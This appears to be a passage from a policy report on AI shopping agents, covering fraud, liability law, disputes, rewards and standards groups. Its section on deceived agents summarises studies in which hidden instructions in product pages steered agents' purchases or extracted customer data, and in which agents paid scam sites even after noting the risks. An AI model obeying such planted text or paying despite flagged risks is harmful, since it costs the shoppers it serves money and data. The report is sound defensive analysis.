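A criminal may use a customer's card through an ordinary shopping agent. The agent is registered and works properly, but the wrong person is giving it orders. The criminal may also break into the customer's account with the agent and change its instructions, a danger Shaffer describes in *Big Firms Bet on Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Payments* for the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta. A mandate stops both kinds of fraud if the customer's own phone has to sign it. If the agent's operator signs for the customer whenever somebody logs in, the criminal may need only a stolen password.

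A criminal may also run an agent built for theft. Simple versions have existed for years. VentureBeat describes bots that try combinations of card numbers until they find valid ones, and cites Visa's figure of $40 billion in fraud prevented between October 2022 and September 2023, much of it involving such attacks. An agent like this should fail a registration check, though it can avoid one by posing as a person. The volume of its attempts can still expose it, because a payment network can see thousands of failures that no single shop would notice.

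In the third case, the woman's agent, card and mandate are all genuine, but somebody has deceived the agent. The shop may be fake and never send anything, or a seller may have planted text in a product page to steer the agent towards its shoes.

Finally, the agent may have made a mistake, such as ordering size 5 instead of size 8. Fraud scoring doesn't help here because nobody has cheated anyone.

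| | Identity check | Mandate | Spending limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal using her card through an ordinary agent | Doesn't help, because the agent is genuine | Stops it if her phone must sign | Caps the loss if the stolen card has a limit |
| Criminal's own agent | Stops it unless it poses as a person | Stops it if the shop or issuer insists on one | Caps the loss if the stolen card has a limit |
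| Her agent, deceived | Doesn't help | Stops only orders outside her stated terms | Caps the loss |
| Her agent, mistaken | Doesn't help | Stops only orders outside her stated terms | Caps the loss |

*Agentic Commerce Bench* (2026), a test of fraud detection for agents that make payments, argues that identity signals can't separate good agent payments from bad ones, because the party using the credential is the one meant to have it. This is true of deceived and mistaken agents, but the claim is too broad for stolen cards. The paper also points out that a shop's demand for payment before delivery, usually a warning sign, is useless as one in direct stablecoin payments under x402, because every honest seller makes the same demand.

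### Experiments on deceived agents

Researchers have tested how easily agents fall for dishonest sellers, mostly in simulated shops where no real money moves.

In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), Bansal, Hua and colleagues built a market in which agents for customers dealt with agents for restaurants and building contractors. The largest version had 100 customers and 300 businesses. A customer's agent searched for businesses, asked about prices and services, received offers and paid. In one set of tests, a business added dishonest content to its description, such as an invented award, fake reviews, a scare story about its rivals or instructions aimed at the customer's agent.

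Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost immune to every tactic, but OpenAI's GPT-4o and two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, were vulnerable to several. Planted instructions often diverted all of these three models' payments to the dishonest business.

However, every model favoured the first offer it received, choosing it between 60 and 100 per cent of the time and hardly ever choosing the third. Sonnet 4.5, which resisted manipulation best, took the first offer every time in some tests. A dishonest seller that answers faster than its competitors may therefore not need any tricks.

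In *Whispers of Wealth*, Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta (2026) attacked a shopping agent that used AP2. The agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash and was always asked to find basketball shoes for outdoor use. It ranked suitable shoes first without an attack, but when one product's description contained a hidden instruction, it ranked that product first in all ten trials. In six of them, the choice clearly contradicted the shopper's request. In another ten trials, a malicious user tried to extract other customers' data and succeeded twice. The signatures on the mandates were valid throughout.

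These are small samples, from one task and one model that is now old. The shopper also had to approve each purchase, so a careful shopper might have noticed the wrong shoes. Gemini 2.5 Flash failed every time in this test, although it resisted most manipulation in the simulated market, apart from some trouble with the strongest planted instructions. How well an agent resists evidently depends on the model, how the developer built the agent, and how the attacker words the text. A common test therefore has to cover the finished agent, because certifying "Gemini" or "Claude" as safe for shopping would mean little.

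AP2's second version defends better against the reuse of old mandates, but *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) found that it still doesn't protect what the agent reads before anyone signs.

*ScamWorld*, published in November 2026, tested agents on rebuilt scam websites. The agents used six recent models, including smaller ones such as Claude Haiku 5.5. All six could complete nearly every task on legitimate sites. On the scam sites, they completed the harmful action in 11 to 35 per cent of cases, depending on the model.

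| What happened on the scam sites | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Agent went ahead when the scam asked for a payment | 28% |
| Agent went ahead when the site directed the payment to a private individual | 22% |
| Agent went ahead when the scam asked for passwords, card details or wallet access | 2% |

The agents were good at protecting secrets and much worse at judging whom to pay. Payment tokens and one-time card numbers keep the real card number from thieves, which the agents already did well, but they don't help when a shop takes $95 and never sends the shoes. Restricting the card to shops the user already knows would help more, though it would also stop the agent from buying a cheaper pair somewhere new.

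In 45 per cent of the runs in which a scam succeeded, the agent had mentioned a specific risk on the site but went ahead anyway. For example, an agent might write that a shop has no address and asks for payment to a personal account, and then pay. Ordinary code could hold any payment after such a remark until the user approves it. This would have caught nearly half of the successful scams in the test, though it would also interrupt some purchases from honest sites that look shabby.

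Agents that buy for businesses also have trouble detecting fraud. In *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), in which agents run a simulated company for a year, the median model bought from 22 per cent of the fraudulent suppliers it contacted.

### Experiments on mistaken agents

On 5 November 2026, Visa (2026) published a test of 22 models from 12 developers on 15 shopping tasks, with three attempts at each. For example, a simulated customer wants a television for video games but doesn't mention the games or the budget. The model has to ask, then buy the right product, or buy nothing if none fits.

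The models failed 42.8 per cent of their attempts. The best passed 82.2 per cent and the worst 28.9 per cent. *AI agents went shopping for TVs and laptops* (Roberts, 2026) reports that Gemini and Muse agents scored highest. The models were also inconsistent, passing all three attempts at a task only 34.2 per cent of the time. Of the failed attempts, 54 per cent still ended in a purchase, which is about 23 per cent of all attempts.

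Not all of those purchases were wrong. Visa also failed a model that chose a suitable television without asking enough questions, because the choice could have been a lucky guess. This is a reasonable way to test a skill, but a customer with a suitable television would not complain to her bank. Visa also sells services meant to make agents trustworthy, so it benefits if people think they need those services. Models often passed on one attempt and failed on the next. That result is harder to dismiss, and it matters to anyone who certifies an agent after a single successful demonstration.

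Allouah and colleagues tested agents for simpler mistakes in a mock shop with eight products. In some tests, the products were identical except that one was slightly better. When one product was 1 per cent cheaper, Claude Sonnet 3.5 missed it more than 63 per cent of the time and GPT-4o about 25 per cent. The newer GPT-4.1 still missed a slightly cheaper product about 9 per cent of the time. Each of these errors costs the user only pennies, and they were much rarer when the discount was 10 per cent.

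The researchers also had an AI program rewrite product descriptions to appeal to agents. In a quarter of the experiments, one rewrite significantly raised the product's share of purchases. The average gain was between 2.5 and 6 percentage points, depending on the agent. Shops have always polished their descriptions, so this isn't fraud, and fraud detectors shouldn't flag it. But a rule against planted text will have to distinguish persuasion from manipulation. A ban on instructions addressed to the agent, or on text that human visitors can't see, would be a workable start.

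### Whether newer models do better

Newer and more capable models generally do better. In Allouah and colleagues' tests, the latest models of 2025 almost never broke an explicit instruction about budget, colour or brand, while older ones sometimes did. In the simulated market, the models that best resisted manipulation were mostly the more capable ones. But progress was uneven. Gemini 2.0 Flash always spotted a product with a slightly higher rating, while the newer Claude Sonnet 4 missed it more than a quarter of the time.

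The tests from November 2026 show that the problem has persisted through several generations of models. They are harder than the earlier tests, so comparing failure rates between them doesn't measure progress. Someone would have to run the same test on each new model to do that. The alliance could do so cheaply, and its members would have a better reason than most to keep the test rigorous if their own losses depended on it.

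### Defences outside the model

Debi and colleagues recommend filtering product pages for planted instructions before the model reads them. They also recommend checking sensitive actions separately, outside the model, as AP2 does with mandates.

*Preference Is Not Permission* (2026) proposes a defence against honest mistakes. Before the agent buys, a second, cheaper model reads only the shopper's stated concern and the product information. If the information doesn't settle the concern, ordinary code stops the agent from buying and makes it ask for confirmation. Suppose the woman needs shoes that suit wide feet, and the page doesn't mention width. The shopping agent may be biased towards buying them because its task is to complete the purchase, but the second model isn't given that task.

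This could also help against planted text, but only partly, because the second model reads the same product information. If a seller lies about the width, both models will use the false figure.

### Why most alarms are false

Like card limits, fraud checks stop some good purchases too. When fraud is rare, the good ones can easily outnumber the bad.

In an invented example, agents make one million purchases, of which 1,000 (0.1 per cent) are fraudulent. A detector that catches 90 per cent of the fraud and wrongly flags 1 per cent of genuine purchases would catch 900 fraudulent purchases and flag 9,990 genuine ones.

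- It stops 900 of the 1,000 frauds and misses 100.
- It also stops 1 per cent of the 999,000 genuine purchases, which is 9,990.
- It therefore raises 10,890 alarms, and 900 of them, or about 8 per cent, are right.

The detector stops about eleven honest purchases for every fraud. Catching more fraud would barely change this, as the table shows.

| Invented detector | Frauds stopped | Genuine purchases stopped | Alarms that are right |
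|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 900 | 9,990 | 8% |
| Catches all the fraud | 1,000 | 9,990 | 9% |
| Wrongly flags 5% of genuine purchases | 900 | 49,950 | 2% |
| Wrongly flags 0.1% of genuine purchases | 900 | 999 | 47% |

The third row shows what could happen if an issuer judges agents by human habits. Because agents buy at odd hours and connect from data centres, many honest purchases would cross the threshold. These false alarms would make the detector almost useless, even though it would miss no more fraud than before.

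Companies that sell fraud detection are trying to reduce false alarms. Visa (2026) says its product for transfers between bank accounts helps cut unnecessary alerts by more than 40 per cent. With a 40 per cent cut, the system in the example would still stop about 6,000 honest purchases, and only 13 per cent of its alarms would be for actual fraud.

A second check that uses different evidence can do more. Suppose the issuer compares every flagged purchase with its mandate, and this clears nine in ten of the genuine purchases but only one in ten of the frauds. That leaves 999 genuine purchases and 810 frauds, so about 45 per cent of the purchases still flagged are fraudulent. This check works against a criminal who has a stolen card and no mandate, but it would also clear most purchases by deceived agents, because their mandates are valid.

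The issuer's response to an alarm also matters. If it declines every flagged payment, 9,990 people don't get what they wanted. If it asks users instead, it sends about twelve questions for each fraud it finds, and users can answer each with a tap. Asking seems clearly better when the purchase can wait until morning. A user can also spot problems that a fraud score doesn't reflect, such as a shop she has never heard of or shoes in the wrong size.

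Anyone who advertises a detector or proposes a common rule should publish both the share of fraud it catches and the share of genuine purchases it stops, because a detector that flags every purchase catches all the fraud.

### No public fraud rate yet

The 0.1 per cent in the example is invented because, as of early December 2026, there appears to be no published fraud rate for purchases by agents. Figures for "AI-enabled fraud" measure something else. For example, a criminal can use AI to write a convincing email, and the victim may then pay without using an agent.

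The gap exists partly because agents still buy little on their own. Visa says the vast majority of systems keep a person involved in the purchase. Wahba (2026), in *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test*, described this year's holiday season as more of a dress rehearsal than a debut and reported that only 23 per cent of adults trust AI to handle transactions. The failure rates in the experiments can't fill the gap, because *ScamWorld* sent its agents to scams on purpose and nobody knows how often an agent would meet one on a normal shopping trip.

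### What shared data would add

Suppose a fake shoe shop takes $95 from each of 40 customers who bank with 40 different issuers. Each issuer sees one complaint, which could be about a lost parcel, but anyone who saw all 40 would recognize the fraud.

Visa can already see a lot of this. Its cardholders make more than 329 billion transactions a year through nearly 14,500 financial institutions, according to BioCatch. Pooling card payments alone would therefore help Visa little, though it would help a small issuer more. The gain would come from combining records that no single member has in full. If the fake shop can no longer take cards, it can ask agents to pay in stablecoins. Chainalysis, which traces payments on blockchains, might recognize the wallet from earlier thefts, while the card networks would know the shop's name and history. Sardine, the other fraud specialist among the founders,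 could compare cases across its own customers. The alliance hasn't said what either company will contribute.

Members would first have to agree on labels. If one issuer reports the size 5 shoes as fraud, everyone's detector will be trained to flag an honest shop. If another files a hijacked agent under "customer changed her mind", a real attack will be missing from the fraud data. The four cases above would do as the first labels, with a fifth for complaints not yet explained. Members would also need to count purchases that went well, because 40 complaints is a high rate for a shop with 50 orders and a low one for a shop with 500,000.

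The shop, the agent's operator, the model version, the amount and the label would be enough to find most patterns, so the shared records need not include the customer's name or full shopping list. The model version is particularly useful because a jump in mistaken purchases the day after an update would point to the update rather than the shops.

A shared warning list could also do harm. A rival could send agents to an honest shop and report every order as a scam, and the shop might lose its sales to all agents at once. Until somebody has checked a new report, members should ask the user whether to go ahead with a purchase rather than refuse the shop outright. The shop should be able to see the accusation and answer it.

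## Settling disputes, losses and rewards after the purchase

Suppose the woman finds a $400 non-refundable airline ticket on her statement. The payment came from the credential she gave her agent, and it is too late to cancel for free. Four different things could have happened, and under present US rules they usually end like this:

| What happened | Who usually bears the $400 | Evidence that decides it |
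|---|---|---|
| A thief stole the credential | The issuer or the airline | Who used the credential, and whose name is on the ticket |
| A fake travel site deceived the agent | The site, or its acquirer if the site has vanished | Whether the airline has a booking for her |
| The agent misread her request | The woman, unless the agent's operator pays | What she asked for, compared with what the agent ordered |
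| The agent did as she asked, and she regrets it | The woman | The same comparison |

### What "unauthorized" means in US law

Two federal rules cover most of these matters. Regulation E applies to debit cards, prepaid cards and bank transfers, and Regulation Z applies to credit cards. Both use "unauthorized" for a payment made by someone who lacked the consumer's permission, whether or not the issuer approved it.

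Under Regulation E (Code of Federal Regulations, 2014, still in force), a transfer is unauthorized if "a person other than the consumer without actual authority" starts it and the consumer gets no benefit. But if the consumer gave that person the card or code, the transfer doesn't count as unauthorized until the consumer tells the bank that the person may no longer use it. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the regulator responsible for both rules, gives the example of a relative or co-worker who spends more than the consumer allowed. The consumer is then "fully liable", according to the CFPB's *Comment for 1005.2 Definitions*.

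Regulation Z has a broader test. A credit card payment is authorized if the person using the card had "actual, implied, or apparent authority", according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Special credit card provisions* (2014). Apparent authority means that the cardholder's conduct made it reasonable for others to think the user had permission. Like Regulation E, the CFPB's *Comment for 1026.12* makes the cardholder liable when a relative or co-worker exceeds the permission they were given.

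Lawyers disagree about whether the law treats an AI agent like the relative. The law firm Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) says it is largely settled between users and banks that a user who gives an agent her card details is generally responsible for its payments, as she would be for a human helper's. Lande (2026), in *New Reg E Liability*, warns that AI tools could dramatically increase what banks owe under the same regulation. The CFPB had issued no rule or guidance on this question by November, according to *Agentic Commerce Regulation in 2026* (2026), a guide from Chargeflow, which helps merchants fight chargebacks.

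The word "person" appears in both the definition and the exception, which makes them hard to apply to software. If software isn't a person, neither one covers it, and the bank can argue that the woman made the payment herself with a tool. If the "person" is the company running the agent, the exception applies because she gave that company her card. A court therefore seems more likely to accept Goodwin's reading, though it could still decide that a rule about relatives should not cover software.

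Companies that send money by bank transfer have less protection. State laws on commercial payments let a bank and its customer agree on a reasonable security procedure. If the bank follows it in good faith, the customer generally has to honour the payment even if nobody at the company authorized it, according to Goodwin.

### The stolen credential

In the first version, a thief copies the card details from the agent's operator and buys a ticket in another name. The woman never gave the thief access, so the purchase is unauthorized under both rules.

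With a credit card, a cardholder owes at most $50, and nothing if the thief used only the card number and its security details online. With a debit card, her liability depends on how quickly she reports the theft. Suppose she learns on Monday that a thief has her card and tells her bank on Friday. Under the CFPB's *Comment for 1005.6 Liability of Consumer for Unauthorized Transfers*, she had to report the theft by midnight on Wednesday to limit her liability to $50.

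| When the thief buys the $400 ticket | When she tells the bank | Most she can owe |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | Wednesday | $50 |
| Tuesday | Friday | $50 |
| Thursday | Friday | $400 |

The limit for late reports is $500, so she could still lose the full $400 for a ticket bought on Thursday. If she also ignores her statement for more than 60 days, her liability for later thefts is unlimited. But the bank can't make her pay more because she was careless or set a harsher limit in her contract. These limits apply when the thief took an "access device", which the CFPB defines broadly enough that it probably includes an agent's payment token.

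She will normally get more protection than the law requires, because the card networks promise that cardholders won't pay for unauthorized transactions, according to the Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (2026). The loss then falls on the issuer or the airline. Suresh, who heads agentic commerce at the payment processor Worldpay, writes in *Agentic commerce liability is still being written* that the issuer generally carries the fraud risk if the agent authenticated properly and used a correctly issued token. If the thief used an ordinary card number with no such check, the airline is more likely to lose the chargeback.

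These disputes mostly rely on familiar evidence. The CFPB suggests that issuers compare a disputed purchase with the cardholder's past purchases and check where the goods went. A ticket has the passenger's name on it, so a dispute over a ticket should be the easiest to settle.

### The deceptive website

In the second version, a fake travel site takes the $400 and sends the agent a forged confirmation. Under both regulations, a payment is unauthorized if a criminal got the card from the consumer by fraud. This rule would cover a second charge that the site made with the stolen details. It fits the first $400 less well, because the agent made that payment with permission. Regulation Z gives her a slightly stronger claim, since it also covers anyone who "otherwise initiated the transaction" through fraud.

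Her better argument is that she never got a ticket. If she paid by credit card, the law lets her dispute a purchase that the seller didn't deliver as agreed, while for a debit card she would rely on the network's chargeback rules. Either way, the chargeback takes the money from the site, or from its acquirer if the site has vanished. The airline can quickly confirm whether she has a ticket by checking for a booking in her name.

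If a seller won't resolve a complaint, credit card users can also take it to the issuer. The claim can't exceed what they still owe for that purchase when they first complain. If the woman has already paid off $300 of the ticket, she can claim only $100 this way, though she can still report a billing error for the full amount if she meets the deadline.

Her case is harder to prove if the travel site is real and sold her a valid ticket, but used hidden text to steer the agent's choice. She would have to show what the agent read, and the seller can change the page afterwards. The agent's operator could save a copy of the page when the agent makes the purchase, which costs almost nothing.

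### The misread request

Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) gives an example of the third version, in which a customer needs to reach a conference in Paris, Texas, and her agent books a trip to Paris, France. If the CFPB's comments on relatives and co-workers apply to agents, she is liable to her bank. Contract law can release someone from a mistake if the other side knew or had reason to know of it, or if enforcing the contract would be extremely unfair. But the airline did nothing wrong, and it had no reason to think that a passenger buying a ticket to France wanted to go to Texas.

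She could still try to recover the $400 from the company that runs the agent. Goodwin considers this the real legal risk, because the federal rules don't address it and courts will have to examine what the user said, how the agent interpreted it and what records exist. The company's terms may describe the agent as a mere tool. That label matters but may not be decisive, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' *AI Concierge Services* (2026), because courts may also consider how the service was designed, what it told the customer and whom the agent was acting for. If the agent belonged to a booking site, it may have been acting for the seller, which would give her a stronger claim.

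An agent can misread what a user wants without breaking any stated instruction. Goodwin describes an agent that books a flight matching every preference, but with only a one-hour connection to clear customs and recheck bags. Travelers don't tell a human travel agent that a connection must be possible. A user could argue that this was an implied condition, but an automated check of the booking against the mandate would find no violation.

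### Regret, and how to tell it from a mistake

In the fourth version, the agent books exactly what the woman asked for and then her plans change. She authorized the purchase and received the ticket, so she has to pay.

The third and fourth versions look identical in the card system because the card, airline and amount are the same. A traveller who changes her mind can say that the agent misunderstood, or that the ticket wasn't "as agreed". Goodwin warns that merchants would bear the cost in practice. Large merchants can pass it to the agent's operator by contract, but small ones usually can't, and a merchant with too many chargebacks may lose its ability to take cards. Suresh says that without a signed record of what the shopper authorized, the outcome of such a dispute is close to random, and that issuers tend to side with the cardholder. A cardholder who admits that her agent made a mistake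 may therefore do worse than one who falsely claims she never authorized the purchase.

A mandate could separate the two if the airline could obtain it. Most consent records still don't reach merchants automatically, according to Chargeflow. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments* suggests that EMVCo's proposed record of users' permissions could become evidence in disputes. The record would have to preserve old versions, because instructions change and what matters is what the customer allowed on the day of the order. Subscription Insider's *AI Agents Raise a New Question* (2026) gives the example of a customer who tells an agent to keep ordering dog food for up to $80 a month and later changes or withdraws the instruction.

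A simpler method is to ask the user to approve each payment just before it is made. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet on 13 November 2026 for some US subscribers, who approve each payment with a check such as Face ID. A traveller who has approved a screen that shows "Paris, France" can hardly claim later that she didn't know the destination.

### What the card networks have decided

Visa began covering agent purchases in its rulebook in April 2026. The 24 October edition has a section on platforms that let agents pay. According to Chargeflow's summary of that section, a platform must verify the cardholder's identity and get consent before it stores a credential or acts on instructions, and the instructions must have an expiry date. The agent may use only criteria that the cardholder set. Order confirmations must remain available for at least 120 days, and Visa can disqualify a platform.

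The same section makes the cardholder responsible for any action the platform takes. This supports the airline in the third and fourth versions, but it doesn't create a new dispute procedure. TinyFish's *The Chargeback Form Has No Box for This*, from a technology company's newsletter, points out that a cardholder who denies an online purchase still uses the same dispute category. The clause also can't make a debit cardholder pay more for a theft than Regulation E allows. Visa's consulting arm has written that payments without a human present need new liability frameworks.

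*The Payment Infrastructure Layer*, an analysis by the law firm FBT Gibbons, compared the two networks after Visa's April change and found that Mastercard's public transaction rules didn't mention agents. TinyFish found no special code for agent purchases in Mastercard's chargeback guide from May 2026. In September, Mastercard began testing a score in the United States that estimates how likely an agent is to have started a payment. The score could at least help issuers count disputes over agent purchases.

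American Express has gone further on requests that an agent misreads. According to the Nilson Report's *Amex to Protect Cardholders Against AI Agent Errors* (2026), it announced in April 2026 that it would protect cardholders against errors by registered agents, which could include buying the wrong item, size or colour, or using the wrong merchant. The agent has to send American Express the customer's authenticated instructions. American Express' *The next generation of commerce* describes the protection as a future offering, and in April the company was still working on the specification for registering agents. Suresh notes that the promise covers the cardholder but doesn't settle which losses the merchant has to absorb.

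In a hypothetical example, if agents booked 10,000 tickets at $400 each and misread 1 per cent of the requests, such a promise would cost $40,000, or $4 per booking. Most travellers would probably rather pay $4 than take a one in a hundred chance of losing $400. If another 1 per cent falsely claimed that their agent had misread them, the cost would double to $8 per booking.

The agent's operator is the best candidate to pay for misread requests, because it can prevent them. An operator that had to refund the trip to France would soon start asking travellers which Paris they meant. The operator should be able to defend itself by showing the customer's mandate or final approval. Otherwise, it would also have to refund customers who simply regretted their purchases.

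### Europe and Britain

European law focuses more on the moment of payment. Its strong customer authentication rules require a bank to check at least two independent proofs of identity, such as the customer's phone and fingerprint. For an online payment, the check must also be tied to a specific amount and payee. A customer who lets her agent search for flights overnight doesn't know either yet, because the agent hasn't chosen the airline.

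Suresh says the rules, as written, can block an agent's purchase. Card systems let a merchant take later payments after a customer has authenticated once, as with a subscription. But FBT Gibbons explains that this requires an earlier transaction with that merchant, and the agent may pick an airline the customer has never used. Agents can still buy in Europe under the right arrangements. Visa (2026) announced in July that agents were making live purchases on participating merchants' websites there.

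If a thief makes the payment, a European bank normally has to refund it, and the customer bears at most €50 unless she acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. The rules are less clear when an agent misreads the customer's request. Britain's rules, which come from the same EU directive, treat a payment as authorized if the payer consented in the agreed way. Chargeflow says the open question there is whether a particular purchase fell within the consent the customer gave her agent.

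The EU is replacing much of the directive with a Payment Services Regulation. Negotiators for the European Parliament and the member governments reached a provisional agreement on it in November 2025, but the older authentication rules still apply until the new ones take effect. The agreement would make banks refund more victims of criminals who impersonate a bank, but that change wouldn't help a customer whose agent was deceived by a fake travel site.

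### What regulators have said about agents

American regulators have mostly held back from regulating agent payments. The Consumer Bankers Association, which represents retail banks, invited several regulators to a symposium in autumn 2025. It wrote afterwards that federal regulators had not issued guidance on agent payments or signalled that they soon would. In September 2026, Federal Reserve governor Christopher Waller called trust the biggest barrier to shopping by agent and listed liability among the unsolved problems. Later that month, Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson said it was not the time for new laws on agents, but warned companies against using agents to escape blame. Chargeflow reports both remarks.

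Britain's Treasury consulted from July to October 2026 on whether its rules on consent, checks and who pays should change for agents. It had not published a response by mid-November.

The European Commission has made the most detailed proposal, in its Digital Fairness Act of 11 November 2026. Consumers would choose whether an agent must confirm every purchase, only some of them, or none. They would keep their consumer rights even if they required no confirmation. Fines could reach 6 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover. The Parliament and member governments still have to agree on a text, and the rules would apply 12 months after the law takes effect. The proposal leaves the validity of contracts to national law, so a court would have to use national law to decide whether the purchase of the ticket to France was valid.

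### When the agent pays in stablecoins

If the agent sends $400 in stablecoins directly from the woman's wallet, she can't get a chargeback in any of the four versions. She has to persuade the seller to refund her, sue, or hope that somebody can freeze the coins. Many stablecoin companies can freeze or reverse transfers, but most require a request from a court or the authorities, according to FBT Gibbons. A thief may have moved the money by then, and nobody will freeze an airline's coins over a ticket to the wrong Paris.

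FBT Gibbons says that Regulation E doesn't protect these payments. The Consumer Bankers Association says only that federal law may not cover some or all of them. Regulation E covers some wallets that can hold a consumer's funds, but a wallet that only stores card details doesn't count as a prepaid account. The CFPB's comments on these definitions don't mention stablecoins. The GENIUS Act, the US stablecoin law of 2025, deals with reserves and redemption but creates no comparable right to dispute a purchase.

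A wallet company could add some protection itself by holding the $400 until the airline confirmed a booking in the woman's name, and returning the money if no confirmation came within a day. This would protect her from the fake site, provided the confirmation came directly from the airline. It wouldn't catch a misread request, because the airline would truthfully confirm the flight to France. Somebody would have to hear both sides to settle that kind of dispute, and the wallet company would have to charge for the service.

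The Consumer Bankers Association warns that agents looking for lower prices may send payments over systems with fewer protections. A shared rule could require agents to get users' consent before making large payments that the users can't reverse.

### Advocacy by firms with a stake in the answer

Rain expects the alliance's early work to include "advocacy on the regulatory questions agentic commerce raises", but didn't say which questions or what the alliance would ask for. An obvious candidate is who pays when an agent misreads a request, because regulators haven't answered that question and every member has money at stake. The alliance could try to influence the European proposal early on, since its text can still change.

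There is a good case for letting these firms advise. They can tell a legislator who wants the mandate to decide disputes that an ordinary payment message has no field for it. They also have reasons to want strong consumer protection. People who fear losing $400 to an agent's mistake won't use an agent, which would be bad for every member. Congress limited consumers' liability for electronic payments in 1978, and the Consumer Bankers Association credits those limits with giving people the confidence to move from cash and cheques to cards. The card networks later gave consumers more protection than the law required.

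But the members would also be advising on their own costs. If the cardholder pays for an agent's mistakes, issuers and networks have fewer disputes to handle and operators have less reason to fix their agents. Visa's rules already make the cardholder responsible for those mistakes. The Consumer Bankers Association suggests that private network rules could fill the gap, since it thinks new legislation is unlikely and may be unnecessary. That would leave much of the decision to companies that profit from the payments.

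The association's symposium included the National Consumer Law Center and the Consumer Federation of America, as well as merchants and regulators. The alliance has no consumer group or large retailer among its founders, so no founder has a direct interest in arguing that the traveller or the airline should pay less.

The Emerging Payments Association Asia launched a similar project in November 2026, a 12-month working group to advise on questions including who bears losses (Bacudo, 2026, *Asia payments group launches AI commerce working group*). Its advisory committee includes Mastercard, Amazon, PayPal and HSBC. The group plans to consult regulators throughout and submit recommendations in 2027 to APEC, a forum of Pacific economies. Like the Alliance, it is an industry group, but it has a retailer on its committee and has said when and to whom it will submit its recommendations.

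Regulators should use the alliance's technical knowledge but be more sceptical of its views on who pays. They could ask it to state who would bear the $400 in each of the four versions, and which members would gain. Consumer groups and merchants could answer the alliance's position much more easily if they knew who would lose money under it.

### Who gets the points

Rain also said the industry still had to define how "loyalty and rewards travel with an agent." The ticket may earn cash back or points through the card, as well as airline miles for the passenger.

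Card rewards depend on which card the agent uses. If it uses a token linked to the woman's own credit card, she should earn her usual points. If it uses a new card from a shopping app, any rewards come from that app's programme, and she may have a small balance there that she never spends. A direct stablecoin payment earns no card rewards. Airline miles depend on her membership number, which the agent has to enter. Visa's rules require agents to pass cardholder details to the merchant, but the agent can't pass on an airline number she never gave it.

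An agent that looks only at the price can choose badly. Suppose an airline sells a ticket for $400 and includes miles worth $20 to a traveller who will use them. A travel site sells the same seat for $392 without miles, and the traveller's card pays 2 per cent cash back on either purchase.

| | Airline | Travel site |
|---|---|---|
| Price | $400.00 | $392.00 |
| Cash back | $8.00 | $7.84 |
| Cost if she will use the miles | $372.00 | $384.16 |
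| Cost if she won't | $392.00 | $384.16 |

The right choice depends on whether she flies often enough to use the miles, which the agent can't tell from the prices. She could tell it once how much a mile is worth to her. The agent would also need a rule never to buy more just to earn a bonus, since spending an extra $100 to collect $20 of points would leave her $80 poorer unless she needed the goods.

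The fees an agent's operator earns can also influence which card or shop the agent picks. The Digital Fairness Act would require an operator to disclose that a merchant pays it for proposing a contract, and to get the consumer's confirmation even if she had chosen to let the agent buy without asking her. As Chargeflow describes it, this requirement covers payments and conflicts involving the merchant, so an operator that earns more from one card than another might need a separate rule.

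Rain launched its own rewards product, Rewards, in June 2026 for companies that run card programmes on its system, according to PYMNTS's *Rain Debuts Native Loyalty for Stablecoin Card Programs* (2026). These companies can offer rewards under their own brand without hiring another supplier, and they control the economics. Farooq Malik, Rain's chief executive, said that successful card programmes "give people a reason to keep spending".

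An agent doesn't need rewards to keep spending, and its user may be using it to spend less. A company that runs both the agent and the card could set the rewards and also how much weight the agent gives them. The user would then struggle to tell whether a card was the best choice for them or for the company. Showing the user the price before and after rewards, along with any fee the company earns, would let them check.

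A refund also has to cancel the rewards earned on the purchase. If the airline returns the $400, the card programme should take back the $8, even if the woman has since changed agents. She should keep the points she earned honestly when she changes agents. The alliance could test both rules by having two agents buy the same refundable ticket with the same card, cancelling one booking, and checking which points remain.

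## Getting competing firms to agree on one standard

Rules about reward points after a refund, or how quickly shops must refuse a stolen key, do little unless competing firms follow the same ones. The alliance is one of about ten groups whose rules could govern purchases by agents. Some of these groups have set payment standards for decades, and one published the first full version of its standard about six weeks after its launch.

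### Who else is writing rules

| Group | Scope | Who takes part | Legal form | Output by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMVCo | Card payments | Six card networks, advised by hundreds of firms | Company owned by the networks | Draft framework for agent payments |
| FIDO Alliance | Login, delegation and mandates | Technology, payment and security firms | Non-profit association | Review of AP2 and Verifiable Intent under way |
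| W3C's payments group | Payments in web browsers | 29 organizations | Group within a non-profit standards body | Standards for browsers |
| Agentic AI Foundation | Software that connects agents to other systems | 247 organizations in August | Part of the non-profit Linux Foundation | Open-source projects and a commerce group |
| x402 Foundation | Payments inside web requests | 40 organizations in July | Part of the Linux Foundation | The x402 protocol |
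| Agentic Commerce Alliance | Merchants' dealings with agents | Commerce and payment firms | Industry initiative | Principles |
| Emerging Payments Association Asia's group | Identity, liability and disputes in Asia | Up to 30 organizations | Working group of a trade association | Policy paper due in November 2027 |
| Personal Agent Protocol | Sign-in and permissions on companies' sites | Meta, Sierra and over 100 partners | Project led by two companies | Version 1.0 |

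EMVCo has a narrow scope but a lot of power, because its owners are American Express, Discover, JCB, Mastercard, UnionPay and Visa. Once they agree on a specification, each can write it into the rules that bind its banks. But EMVCo moves slowly. It announced its work on agent payments on 20 November 2025 (EMVCo, 2025) and took more than nine months to produce a draft for discussion. It is also coordinating with the FIDO Alliance, W3C and two other technical bodies (EMVCo, 2026).

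The FIDO Alliance publishes open specifications and certifies products that follow them. Wallet companies have a reason to comply because they can show customers the certification.

W3C, which sets technical standards for the web, has a Web Payments Working Group with members the alliance lacks. They include people from Apple and Google, which make the most widely used browsers, and from the Merchant Advisory Group, which represents large retailers on payments.

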